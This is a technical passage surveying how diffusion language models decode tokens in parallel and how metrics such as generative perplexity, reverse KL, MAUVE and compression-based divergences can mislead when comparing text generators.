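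Many samplers try to adapt the number of steps by writing every token whose confidence exceeds a threshold, or only the most confident one if none does. This works perfectly for shuffling if the network is perfect and the threshold is above 0.5, because no item has a probability above 0.5 until only one remains. It can fail completely when the model has to replace one random item. In a list of 11, the network is 91% confident that each item should stay, so a sampler that uses a threshold of 0.9 and picks the most likely token at every position copies the whole list unchanged. With ten items or fewer and the same threshold, it writes one token at a time and succeeds.

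Kang and colleagues also calculated that a sampler that knew the best threshold for each example would be much faster than the real threshold methods at similar accuracy. Of four other recent sampling methods, WINO improved on the threshold rule, two did worse, and one did better only at high speeds. Two methods that remask finished tokens brought no significant improvement. Asking the model to reason step by step made parallel decoding more accurate but took eight times as many output tokens, which cancels much of the gain in speed.

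Kang and colleagues found that GSM8K was among the tasks that parallel decoding hurt least, but Feng and colleagues saw performance on it fall sharply. The studies used different models and samplers, and Kang and colleagues ranked GSM8K against tasks such as shuffling, which are unusually sensitive to parallel decoding. A mild loss on GSM8K with a larger model therefore doesn't show that its sampler handles dependence between tokens well.

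### Total correlation in LLaDA and Dream

Total correlation has no simple formula for ordinary text, but a diffusion model can estimate it. Asadov and colleagues masked blocks of four neighbouring tokens in Wikipedia articles and Python problems. They added up the entropies of the four separate predictions, then estimated the joint entropy by revealing the tokens one at a time in 64 random orders. Subtracting the joint entropy from the sum gives the estimated total correlation, which is the forward KL that a sampler adds by writing the block in one step.

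The table converts their averages from bits to nats. They measured blocks of eight only for the base models.

| Model | 4 tokens, later text hidden | 4 tokens, later text visible | 8 tokens, later text hidden | 8 tokens, later text visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base | 3.8 | 1.2 | 12.7 | 6.5 |
| LLaDA instruct | 3.5 | 1.2 | – | – |
| Dream-Coder base | 3.4 | 1.2 | 11.1 | 5.8 |
| Dream-Coder instruct | 1.8 | 0.4 | – | – |

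The "later text hidden" columns apply to a sampler that continues a prompt. In those columns, doubling the block size more than triples the loss per block, so halving the number of steps raises forward KL per token by about two thirds. Visible later text reduces the loss because it leaves fewer possibilities for the block.

For the base models, blocks of four lose 0.85 to 0.95 nats per token, which would multiply perplexity by 2.3 to 2.6. Exact calculations by Turok and colleagues show a fivefold increase for a different model that writes four tokens at a time from left to right. The estimate of 0.85 to 0.95 nats is probably too low for prose. When Asadov and colleagues measured the loss from parallel writing more directly on some blocks, it was typically 0.3 to 0.8 nats higher for the base models on prose and whenever later text was hidden.

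The two measurements differ because a trained network's predictions in different orders may not fit any single joint distribution. When the mismatch is large, the estimate no longer measures total correlation and can even be negative. This happened with Dream-Coder instruct on prose, where the direct measurement was 3 to 4 nats higher, so the model's low averages in the table don't mean that it can safely write in parallel.

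These figures suggest that the total correlation bound gives no useful guarantee for the schedules of Chen and colleagues on ordinary prose. A text's total correlation is at least the sum of the total correlations within its blocks, each conditioned on the text before it. At 3.4 nats per block, a 1,024-token text would have a total correlation of at least 870 nats. Even for a forward KL of 1 nat, the formula then gives thousands of steps, while writing one token at a time takes only 1,024. Dual total correlation might be smaller, but we can't tell from these measurements.

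They also don't measure how much nonsense the samplers produce. A loss of 3.8 nats could mean that up to 98% of blocks are impossible, or that the sampler produces only sensible phrases but in the wrong proportions. Telling these cases apart requires reverse total correlation or a direct check of the output.

Asadov and colleagues also asked how well a sampler can estimate total correlation from its separate predictions alone. For blocks of four tokens, the best method was typically off by 0.5 to 0.8 nats on every model except Dream-Coder instruct. Most of its accuracy came from the upper limit that the entropies set on total correlation, because typical blocks had about half that limit. Rules that average confidence over the block tracked total correlation better than rules that use only the least confident token, as threshold samplers do. The comparison used fixed blocks, so it doesn't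 show which rule would produce better text.

### Repairs and current practice

Recent fixes change either which tokens the sampler writes in the same step or what the network predicts. *DAPD*, a 2026 method that needs no extra training, takes the first approach. It uses the network's attention, which controls how much each position draws on the others, to build a graph linking masked tokens that interact strongly. In each step, it writes only tokens that are not linked to each other.

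If the graph is accurate, this avoids breaking the dependencies that would add the most forward KL. It may protect less against rare clashes. In the earlier example of two digits that are almost independent but never both 1, drawing them together adds only 0.011 nats, so a graph of strong interactions could easily leave out the link. The sampler would then write an impossible pair 1% of the time.

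*TAD* (2026) takes the second approach and retrains the model by distillation from its own generation process. Drawing tokens independently causes a loss even when the model's predictions for real text are exact, but a retrained network can reduce clashes by favouring one answer, such as "New York" over "Los Angeles". This would improve results on accuracy tests and on reverse KL, which Kawamura and colleagues used to judge their blended inputs, but it would worsen forward KL because the text would be less varied. Comparing these repairs on a single score would therefore favour those whose errors the score doesn't measure.

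Current samplers still rely heavily on the model's confidence, often while generating text in blocks from left to right. At DiffusionGemma's speed of around 20 tokens per pass, a sampler can avoid clashes between tokens written together only if the existing text nearly determines most of those tokens, or if the sampler can correct them later.

The problem also appears in Mercury, a closed commercial diffusion model built for speed. Kang and colleagues tested it on lists of 5 to 20 names. It reversed the lists almost perfectly, but failed more often at shuffling them as they grew longer. Autoregressive models were better at shuffling than at reversing. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, by Zhong, Gu and colleagues, tested eight diffusion models with up to 100 billion parameters on 58 benchmarks. The models still lagged behind autoregressive models of similar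 size, which the paper attributes mainly to parallel prediction weakening the dependence between tokens.

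## Where reverse KL and generative perplexity fail

Reverse KL barely rises when a generator leaves out most of what people write, but it becomes infinite if the generator has any chance of producing a text that people would never write. Nobody can compute reverse KL for ordinary prose, so researchers usually report generative perplexity, which scores the generated text with a separate language model. Generative perplexity has a worse fault, since the generator with the best possible score writes the same text every time.

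### The price of leaving text out

Since a generator that copies P exactly on a share w of real text and writes nothing else has a reverse KL of −ln w, dropping 99% of real text costs only 4.6 nats, exactly what 99% nonsense costs in forward KL. To see why the two match, suppose Q puts all its probability on a set of texts B, to which P gives probability w. Let P_B be P restricted to B and rescaled to add up to 1. On B, P(x) is w times P_B(x), so

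$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = -\ln w + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_B) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad 1-w \;\le\; 1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$$

This is the earlier limit on nonsense with P and Q swapped, so a model with a reverse KL of 1 nat can miss 63% of real text.

Small omissions also add up over long texts. Suppose a sampler copies P except that, at every token, it never uses the rarest continuations, which together make up 0.1% of what real writers would put there. Over 1,024 tokens its reverse KL is only 1.02 nats, but it cannot produce 64% of real texts. A sampler that otherwise copies P has the same reverse KL whether it leaves out everything written about medicine or a random set of texts that makes up an equal share of real text.

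Such losses are hard to notice from the generator's output. *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (Nicoli, Anders and colleagues, 2023) studies generators that sample the states of a physical field on a grid. The target density is e^(−S(x))/Z. Physicists can calculate S for any state but don't know the constant Z. Training minimises the average of S(x) + ln q(x) over the generator's own samples, which equals reverse KL minus ln Z.

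If the target has two equal modes and the generator copies one of them perfectly, S(x) + ln q(x) has the same value for every sample, just as it would for a perfect generator. The value is too high by ln 2, but nobody can detect this without knowing Z. An estimate of Z from these samples is half the true value, so the free energy, which physicists calculate from ln Z, is also wrong. Nicoli and colleagues found biased free energies in the phase where their target had two modes.

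*Beyond ELBOs* (2024) evaluates samplers of this kind and likewise finds that scores averaged over a sampler's own output are less sensitive to lost modes. It therefore adds scores averaged over the target, including one based on forward KL.

### One impossible text

Suppose one sampler writes an impossible text once in a billion attempts and another does so half the time. Reverse KL is infinite for both, although the first is almost flawless. An estimate from 1,000 samples of the first would nearly always be finite, and therefore wrong, because the chance that the samples include an impossible text is one in a million.

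The usual remedy is to replace zero probabilities with a small constant, as Zhang and colleagues did in their two-digit example. The table shows the resulting reverse KL when the impossible texts get a total probability of δ and the sampler is otherwise perfect.

| Impossible share of output | δ = 10^−8 | δ = 10^−30 | δ = 10^−100 | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 | infinite |
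| 1% | 0.13 | 0.63 | 2.2 | infinite |
| 50% | 8.5 | 34 | 114 | infinite |

Smoothing distinguishes the samplers, but each value is roughly the share of impossible texts in the sampler's output times ln(1/δ), so the choice of δ sets the scale. It can also decide which of two samplers scores better. A sampler that writes no nonsense but covers only half of real text has a reverse KL of 0.69 nats. The sampler with 1% nonsense has a lower reverse KL than that at δ = 10^−30 and a higher one at δ = 10^−100, and the ranking switches at about 3 × 10^−33. No amount of data can show which δ is right, because the impossible texts never occur in the data.

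The problem is similar but milder for ordinary prose, where few texts are strictly impossible. Reverse KL depends on exactly how improbable the worst outputs are, and no corpus is large enough to distinguish a probability of 10^−30 from one of 10^−100.

### Replacing P with a scoring model

Generative perplexity avoids infinite values and the need to know P by scoring the output with a trained language model, R, usually GPT-2 large from 2019. Its output layer gives every token a positive probability, so no text has infinite surprise. These positive probabilities act as smoothing, and the penalty for nonsense depends on how low they are.

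For texts of L tokens, the logarithm of generative perplexity times L is the average surprise of a whole generated text under R. Adding and subtracting ln Q(x) inside the average splits it in two:

$$L \ln(\text{generative perplexity}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[-\ln R(x)\big] = H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

Ordinary perplexity splits into H(P) and KL(P‖Q), and H(P) is the same for every model. In generative perplexity, the first term is instead the generator's own entropy, so the score improves if the generator moves closer to R, but also if its output becomes less varied. The toy language illustrates this effect, with R equal to the true distribution P.

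| Generator | H(Q) | KL(Q‖R) | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untruncated toy model | 1.03 | 0.43 | 2.07 |
| Perfect copy of R | 0.72 | 0 | 1.43 |
| Top-p, threshold 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 1.40 |
| Always "it rained" | 0 | 0.51 | 1.29 |

The score correctly gives last place to the model that often writes "rained it". But it ranks the perfect copy below a sampler that never makes the rare slip, and it gives first place to a generator that always produces the same sentence.

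The same thing happens with any scoring model. Let x* be the text to which R gives the highest probability. Every text has a surprise of at least −ln R(x*), and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[-\ln R(x)\big] \;\ge\; -\ln R(x^*)$$

A generator that always writes x* reaches this minimum. A perfect copy of R scores H(R), which is higher unless all texts R can produce are equally likely. Franca and Tong add that if a generator copies R but writes x* in a growing share of cases, its average surprise falls linearly all the way to collapse.

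R is also an imperfect stand-in for P. A generator that reproduced human writing exactly would get the same score under R as human writing does. For OpenWebText, a collection of web pages and the standard dataset for small diffusion models, that score is about 15 to 17 under GPT-2 large. A score below this range means that the text is more predictable to GPT-2 large than human writing is.

*Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a generative perplexity of 7.30 for ELF, a diffusion model that works on continuous representations of tokens, and 35.36 for an autoregressive model. However, a sample of 1,024 ELF texts contained only 20% of the distinct words in an equally large sample of real texts, while the autoregressive model covered 54%.

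### Word lists that outscore trained models

Researchers have long known that repetitive text can have a low generative perplexity, so many also report unigram entropy, which is the entropy of the token frequencies within each text, averaged over all generated texts. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026), for example, plots the two scores against each other. A text that repeats one word has a unigram entropy of zero, while most texts in OpenWebText fall between 5.2 and 5.7 nats.

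In the October 2026 version of their paper, Franca and Tong show that this check is too weak. They built four samplers that involve no training and never consult the scoring model:

- Top-k IID draws every token independently from the k most common tokens, in proportion to their frequency.
- Mirror-k draws the first half of the text in the same way and then copies it as the second half.
- Periodic-k lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency and starts again at the end of the list.
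- Phrase bank-m strings together random five-token phrases from the m most common in the training data.

The table gives their results for texts of up to 1,024 tokens. MAUVE compares a set of generated texts with a set of real ones, and 1 is the best score.

| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Autoregressive baseline | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 |
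| MDLM, a masked diffusion model | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
| Top-64 IID | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |

Periodic-400 outputs the same meaningless list every time, beginning with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of". It still beats the autoregressive model on both of the usual scores. Only one trained model in the benchmark had a lower generative perplexity than Periodic-400. That model scored 19.3, and its outputs were unusually similar to one another.

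Periodic-400 scores well because its list runs about two and a half times in each text. GPT-2 gives the first pass a low probability, but by the second, the whole list is in its context and it can predict what comes next. Shorter lists repeat more often and score even better. Lists of roughly 180 to 280 tokens score between 4.73 and 7.14, well below real text, and their unigram entropy is within the normal range.

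The other samplers are weaker evidence. An entropy check would reject Top-64 IID and Phrase bank-5000, because their entropy is well below the range of real text. Mirror-5000's entropy only just reaches that range.

Jiang and colleagues got similar results from fluent writing. They searched real OpenWebText passages for one with low surprise and above-average unigram entropy, and copied it 1,024 times. Generative perplexity fell from 14.91 for ordinary real text to 6.43, and unigram entropy rose from 5.44 to 5.74. They also mixed texts that repeat themselves with texts stitched together from unrelated passages. The repetitive texts had too little unigram entropy and the stitched texts had too much, but the mixture's average was 5.441, very close to the 5.436 of real text. Its generative perplexity was 11.37, also lower than that of real text.

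### Why entropy checks do not repair the score

Unigram entropy measures variety within each text but doesn't measure whether the texts differ from one another. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for any generator of equal-length texts, there is a generator with at most three different outputs that has the same generative perplexity and unigram entropy. Each text is a point on a plane, with its surprise on one axis and its unigram entropy on the other. A generator's two scores are a weighted average of its points. This average lies inside a triangle whose corners are three of those points, so those three texts, in the right proportions, give the same scores.

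The best trade-offs lie on the edge of the region of achievable scores, and a generator can reach any of them by producing only two texts. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) proves this for any two scores that grade texts one at a time. A better scoring model, or a human judge who rates each text separately, therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

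A more direct repair would use the decomposition to subtract H(Q) and keep KL(Q‖R), but samples alone don't reveal the entropy of whole texts. If all 1,024 texts in a sample are different, the obvious estimate is ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, whether the generator can write thousands of texts or trillions. The entropy of real text at this length is probably in the thousands of nats.

Franca and Tong also consider position-wise entropy. It takes the tokens that different generated texts have at the same position, computes their entropy, and averages over positions. A generator that always writes the same text gets zero, so this measure catches Periodic-400. It is also much easier to estimate, which makes it tempting to subtract it in place of H(Q). Because H(Q) is L times the position-wise entropy minus the total correlation of the generator's tokens, the adjusted score is

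$$\ln(\text{generative perplexity}) - H_{\text{position}} = \frac{1}{L}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R) - \text{total correlation of } Q\Big)$$

A generator can now improve its score by making its tokens depend on one another in any way. Mirror does this by copying the first half of each text into the second. The copied half has the same token frequencies at every position as independent draws would, so position-wise entropy doesn't change, but GPT-2 can predict it easily. After the adjustment, Mirror scores better than every trained diffusion model in the benchmark.

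### A rounding error that improved the scores

The weakness of generative perplexity had already misled researchers by 2024. Several papers had reported that masked diffusion models beat autoregressive models on this metric when given enough sampling steps. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng et al., 2024) traced the advantage to a rounding error in the code that picks tokens.

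The code picks a token by adding a random bonus to each token's log-probability and taking the token with the highest total. The bonus is −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With exact arithmetic, this selects every token with the correct probability. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2^−24, so the bonus cannot exceed about 16.6. In 64-bit arithmetic, the limit is about 36.7.

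The lower limit matters because an unlikely option needs a large bonus to be chosen. In these samplers, one option at each masked position is to stay masked. At the start of a run with 2,048 steps, the mask symbol is about 20 million times as likely as a token to which the model assigns a probability of one in 10,000. The largest possible bonus offsets a factor of only 17 million, so the token can be chosen only if the mask symbol gets a low bonus. Rare tokens therefore appear too seldom, much as if the temperature were lower, and more steps make the problem worse.

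Zheng and colleagues confirmed the cause by running the 64-bit code with the 32-bit limit on the bonus.

| Score | 64-bit code | 64-bit code with the 32-bit limit | 32-bit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative perplexity | 126.11 | 28.64 | 31.24 |
| Unigram entropy | 5.66 | 5.12 | 5.17 |

These averages come from only eight texts each, but the gap is very large. With the error fixed, masked diffusion models scored around 100, while comparable autoregressive models scored below 40. In an extreme case with 50,000 steps, the faulty sampler scored below 15 with text that was largely the word "lane".

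The error may still affect comparisons. For MDLM with 1,024 steps, Franca and Tong report a generative perplexity of 110.5, but Jiang and colleagues report 42.25. The likely explanation is a difference in precision, because Amin and colleagues measured 107.1 with 64-bit numbers and 42.5 with 32-bit.

Amin and colleagues also found that the faulty arithmetic can be useful. They deliberately combined 32-bit numbers with a temperature of 0.9, without retraining MDLM, and reached a generative perplexity of 41.3 in 64 steps. A language model judged the texts in groups of eight, rating the quality of each text and sorting the group by content. Both quality and variety rose at every number of steps. With 256 steps, quality rose from 4.92 to 5.99 out of 10 and variety from 8.67 to 9.02. Four other judges also rated the sharper sampler higher for quality throughout, though not all of the differences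 were statistically clear.

Lowering the temperature alone worsened the network's predictions for held-out text in all 15 comparisons but reduced generative perplexity by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. Worse predictions can produce better text partly because favouring likely tokens during parallel decoding can make clashes such as "New Angeles" rarer.

In this case, lower generative perplexity indicated better text. But when Amin and colleagues compared MDLM with DiDi-Instruct, a distilled model, DiDi-Instruct's generative perplexity was lower by a factor of 1.5 to 4.7, yet the judge rated MDLM's quality higher in seven of eight comparisons and equal in the other. The judge also rated MDLM's text more varied in all eight. DiDi-Instruct often repeated fluent passages. The comparison used only 40 texts per setting, so the exact margins are uncertain.

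### Comparing models across a range of entropies

Pynadath and colleagues argue against comparing models at a single setting because a small change in temperature can greatly change generative perplexity. They show that the ranking of three diffusion models changes when their temperatures vary between 0.875 and 1. They report that the models' unigram entropies are within about 0.3 nats of one another, but their table shows a gap of 0.8 nats in one case.

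Their alternative is a generative frontier. Researchers run each model at many temperatures, plot generative perplexity against unigram entropy, and compare the curves. If two generators have the same generative perplexity, the decomposition implies that the one with higher entropy H(Q) has lower KL(Q‖R). NVIDIA, where several members of Zheng's team worked, also recommends plotting the trade-off.

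Frontiers don't always give a single winner. Pynadath and colleagues compared models at 128 steps and an entropy of 5.432 nats, the average for OpenWebText. Duo had the lowest generative perplexity at 57.3, followed by MDLM at 60.6 and CANDI at 67.0. When they instead matched the perplexity of real text, CANDI did best, with the highest entropy.

The method assumes that unigram entropy ranks generators in the same order as the entropy of whole texts. Pynadath and colleagues defend this by arguing that unigram entropy approximates the average entropy at each position, which limits the entropy of the whole text. The approximation fails for Periodic-400, which has a unigram entropy of 5.93 nats but an average entropy of zero at each position. The limit can also fail, as with a generator that picks one of 50,000 tokens at random and repeats it throughout. Its unigram entropy is zero, but its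 texts have an entropy of 10.8 nats.

Unigram entropy also cannot replace H(Q) per token in the formula. Real text has a unigram entropy of 5.44 nats and a generative perplexity of about 15, whose logarithm is 2.7. Subtracting the entropy from this logarithm would give a KL divergence of −2.7 nats per token, but KL divergence cannot be negative.

The frontier rule can misrank text, as the copied passage of Jiang and colleagues shows. The passage beats ordinary real text on both axes, so the rule would place it closer to GPT-2's distribution than human writing is. But its entropy is zero, so its KL(Q‖R) equals its surprise, 1.86 nats per token. Human writing is closer than that as long as its entropy exceeds 0.84 nats per token, an ideal perplexity of only 2.3.

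The assumption is more reasonable when comparing one model at several temperatures, because lowering the temperature usually reduces both kinds of entropy. Frontiers are therefore good for testing whether a new sampler does more than lower the temperature. They are less reliable for comparing models that may have lost variety in different ways, as distilled models often have.

Frontiers may also fail to show real improvements. Pynadath and colleagues found that models trained for 50,000 steps had nearly the same frontiers as models trained for a million. They leave open whether training had stopped helping or generative perplexity was too coarse to detect the gains.

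### What generative perplexity can still show

Generative perplexity can show that something is wrong with a generator if the target is the score of real text, not the lowest possible score. A perfect generator would match that score apart from sampling error. MDLM clearly fails this test with a score of 110.5, which means GPT-2's average loss per token is 1.9 nats higher on MDLM's text than on real text. ELF also fails, because its score of 7.30 is too low. A matching score is only weak evidence that a generator is good, since Periodic-400 comes close with a list of common words.

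Generative perplexity is also useful for finding faults in a sampler. More steps should bring a diffusion sampler closer to its model's distribution, so a score that keeps falling far below that of real text suggests an error in the code or a loss of variety. Zheng and colleagues found the rounding error by investigating such a score.

Generative perplexity can yield a proper divergence if the generator's own probabilities are available. Averaging −ln Q(x) over the generated texts estimates the entropy H(Q), and subtracting this from the average surprise under R estimates KL(Q‖R). This is easy for an autoregressive model, with or without truncation. The exact likelihood method of Turok and colleagues should make it possible for diffusion samplers that choose positions by a fixed rule.

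Repetition alone no longer improves the result, and Periodic-400 would get about 3,050 nats per text. But the result is still a reverse KL, measured against GPT-2 instead of human writing. A generator that reproduced GPT-2's distribution on 1% of GPT-2's texts and never wrote the rest would get only 4.6 nats.

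## Measuring coverage and fidelity separately

Evaluating a generator takes at least two numbers, because it can leave out things that people write and also write things that people never would. Coverage is how much of real writing the generator can produce, and fidelity is how much of its output could pass for real writing. A program can count errors directly in code or arithmetic, but for ordinary prose, researchers have to compare samples of real and generated text, and the result depends heavily on which features they compare.

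### Precision and recall

Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, split each distribution into a part that P and Q share, μ, and a remainder:

$$P = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\,\nu_P \qquad\qquad Q = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\,\nu_Q$$

Here ν_P is what the generator misses and ν_Q is what it adds. The generator then has precision α at recall β. Precision corresponds to fidelity and recall to coverage. Since there are many ways to choose the shared part, the result is a curve. For small examples, each positive number λ gives one point on it:

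$$\alpha = \sum_x \min\big(\lambda P(x),\, Q(x)\big) \qquad\qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}$$

In the toy language, real writers produce "it rained" 60% of the time, "it snowed" 40% and "rained it" never, while the generator produces them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The generator's precision is 75% at full recall and reaches its maximum of 80% at 96% recall. Sajjadi and colleagues prove that the highest precision on the precision-recall curve is the share of output inside P's support, which is one minus the sequence error rate. The highest recall is the share of real text inside Q's support.

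These two maximum values don't depend on how often each text occurs. If real writers produce "rained it" 1% of the time, as in the first section's table, both values are 100%, even though the generator writes it twenty times too often. Alaa and colleagues criticise standard precision and recall for this reason. The full curve reveals the fault, because precision reaches 100% only when recall falls to 5%. But Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024) note in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* that most later versions of the method concentrate on the extreme values. In a follow-up, *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) estimate whole curves by treating the task as binary classification.

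Real texts and images almost never repeat exactly, so Sajjadi and colleagues sort samples into 20 clusters of similar items and compare how often each cluster occurs in the real and generated sets. In one test, the real data were photographs from five classes. They compared these with two other sets, one missing a class and one with an extra class. Both sets had similar Fréchet distances, a common single-number score for images. Their precision–recall curves were very different, because the set missing a class lost recall and the set with an extra class lost precision.

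A generator that copies its training data can have perfect precision and recall. Alaa and colleagues therefore add a third measure, authenticity, the share of samples that are not copies or near-copies of training examples.

### MAUVE

MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) introduced in *MAUVE*, builds a similar curve from KL divergences. Forward and reverse KL are often infinite for text generators, so MAUVE compares P and Q with a mixture of the two:

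$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q, \qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

KL(P‖R_λ) measures lost coverage, and KL(Q‖R_λ) measures lost fidelity. Both are finite because the mixture R_λ gives positive probability to every text that P or Q can produce. R_λ(x) is at least λP(x), so the ratio P(x)/R_λ(x) is at most 1/λ and KL(P‖R_λ) is at most ln(1/λ). By the same argument, KL(Q‖R_λ) is at most ln(1/(1−λ)).

The table gives both divergences for the toy generator that writes "rained it" 20% of the time when real writers never do.

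| λ | KL(P‖R_λ), coverage | KL(Q‖R_λ), fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Approaching 1 | 0 | infinite |

At one end of the range, the coverage column reaches ordinary forward KL, and at the other, the fidelity column reaches reverse KL. No other choice of reference distribution would make both divergences smaller than a mixture does. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, prove this from the identity

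$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R) = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)+\mathrm{KL}(R_\lambda\|R)$$

The last term is zero only when R is the mixture itself.

MAUVE converts each divergence d to e^(−5d), which maps zero to 1 and infinity to 0. It then plots the two results against each other and uses the area under the curve as a single score. Identical distributions score 1, and the toy generator scores about 0.75.

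The area does not show which fault the generator has, because it stays the same when P and Q are swapped. Suppose "rained it" made up 20% of real text, and a generator never wrote it but wrote "it rained" 60% of the time and "it snowed" 40%. That generator would also score 0.75, although it writes no nonsense and instead misses a fifth of real text. Single points in the middle of the curve can also mislead, and only the ends separate the two faults cleanly. At λ = 0.5, the coverage divergence in the table is more than twice the fidelity divergence, although the generator in the table can write every real text and its main fault is nonsense.

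For real prose, the standard procedure runs every text through GPT-2 large, takes the network's internal features at the last token, sorts all the texts into about 500 clusters and computes the curve from the cluster frequencies. Pillutla and colleagues tested eight combinations of GPT-2 size and sampling method. The rank correlation with people's judgments of how human-like the text was came out at 0.95 for MAUVE and 0.81 for generative perplexity.

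MAUVE scores also depend on sample size. Franca and Tong found that every trained model they tested scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024, and that one diffusion model, Duo, dropped from fourth place to eighth as the sample grew. Scores from papers with different sample sizes are therefore not comparable.

### What features leave out

Clustering changes what MAUVE measures. Let c(x) be the cluster of a text, or any other feature computed from it. The chain rule then splits forward KL into two parts:

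$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathrm{KL}(P_c\,\|\,Q_c) + \mathbb{E}_{c\sim P}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x\mid c)\,\|\,Q(x\mid c)\big)\big]$$

A feature-based metric measures only the first part, as Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) point out in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*. A generator could produce each feature value exactly as often as it occurs in real text, even if everything it wrote was nonsense. Any comparison of the features would still give it a perfect score, whether it used forward KL, reverse KL or the area under a curve.

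For example, the output of the sampler that writes "New Angeles" and "Los York" half the time is indistinguishable from real text if the features record only how often each word occurs in each position. A metric that also records pairs of words would detect the mismatches, but could still miss an inconsistency between distant sentences. Apart from sampling error, a large feature distance therefore proves that two distributions differ, but a small one doesn't prove that they are close.

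Pimentel and colleagues tested what cluster-based scores detect by altering real web texts and comparing them with unaltered ones. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" barely changed the scores, and the altered text still scored better than text from GPT-2 XL. Shuffling the words changed the scores a lot, and so did swapping the first halves of different documents, so the clusters do capture some coherence. Cluster-based scores also agreed better with human ratings than scores based on estimated text probabilities, whichever divergence was used. Reverse KL between clusters did slightly better than MAUVE's area. Most of MAUVE's success therefore seems to come from the features it clusters. Its insensitivity to missing articles may matter little because modern generators rarely omit them.

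*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tests MAUVE on texts in which ten consecutive tokens were replaced with random ones. The table shows how much the score fell when computed with features from GPT-2 and from RoBERTa, a network that reads text in both directions.

| Position of the random tokens | GPT-2 features | RoBERTa features |
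|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.3% | −96.1% |
| Middle | −6.5% | −89.7% |
| End | −99.4% | −96.3% |

GPT-2's features come from the last token and mostly reflect the words just before it. RoBERTa's features don't have this problem, but neither set reliably detected when sentences were in the wrong order. Features from ELECTRA, a network trained to spot replaced words, detected this reliably.

### Jeffreys coding divergence

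Franca and Tong avoid neural features by using data compression. Because code length reflects surprise, the extra length a compressor needs for unfamiliar text estimates a KL divergence. Their measure, Jeffreys coding divergence, takes four steps:

1. Fit one compressor to 512 real texts and another to 512 generated texts, then freeze both so that they can't adapt to new text.
2. Compress 512 other real texts with each. The extra bits that the generated-text compressor needs, divided by the length of the texts in bytes, measure lost coverage, KL(P‖Q).
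3. Compress 512 other generated texts with each. The extra bits that the real-text compressor needs measure lost fidelity, KL(Q‖P).
4. Average the two results.

If the compressors had learned the probabilities in the first section's table exactly, the generated-text compressor would use an average of 0.26 extra bits per real sentence, and the real-text compressor would use an average of 0.62 extra bits per generated sentence. These are the table's forward and reverse KL, converted from nats to bits.

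Reporting the two directions separately can reveal differences that their average hides. The autoregressive baseline and the diffusion model ELF-M have almost the same average, 0.113 and 0.115 bits per byte. But ELF-M has a coverage error of 0.181 and a fidelity error of only 0.050, which suggests plausible text with too little variety. Another diffusion model, Plaid, is balanced, at 0.085 and 0.075.

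The compressors predict each bit from at most the previous 20 bits (two and a half bytes). They can detect odd spellings and letter combinations but not whether the end of a sentence fits its beginning. Even the Mirror-5000 sampler, which produces meaningless text, scored 0.479, barely worse than the weakest trained model's 0.456. A longer context would need far more text, because even 20 bits allow about a million contexts, many of which never occur in 512 documents.

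### How the rankings change

Franca and Tong compared eleven diffusion models and an autoregressive baseline on these measures and several others, with 1,024 texts from each model. The table shows some of the results. Energy distance compares hand-built features, such as how a text refers to people and places. The last two columns show Elo ratings, which rank competitors by the pairwise contests they win.

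| Generator | Generative perplexity | MAUVE | Jeffreys coding divergence | Energy distance | Language-model judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive baseline | 35.3 | 0.925 | 0.113 | 0.411 | 1681 | 1511 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 0.896 | 0.080 | 0.433 | 2026 | 1594 |
| ELF-M | 22.0 | 0.862 | 0.115 | 0.859 | 1817 | 1628 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 0.827 | 0.117 | 0.810 | 1505 | 1406 |
| LangFlow | 37.0 | 0.818 | 0.179 | 0.213 | 1527 | 1552 |
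| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 0.307 | 0.456 | 2.393 | 1691 | 1459 |

The autoregressive baseline has the best MAUVE score, Plaid the best Jeffreys coding divergence, and LangFlow the best energy distance. CoBit-M has the lowest generative perplexity of the trained generators but the worst average rank across the six measures that compare its texts with real ones. With more sampling steps, its generative perplexity fell below that of human writing, but its energy distance got worse and its texts became more alike.

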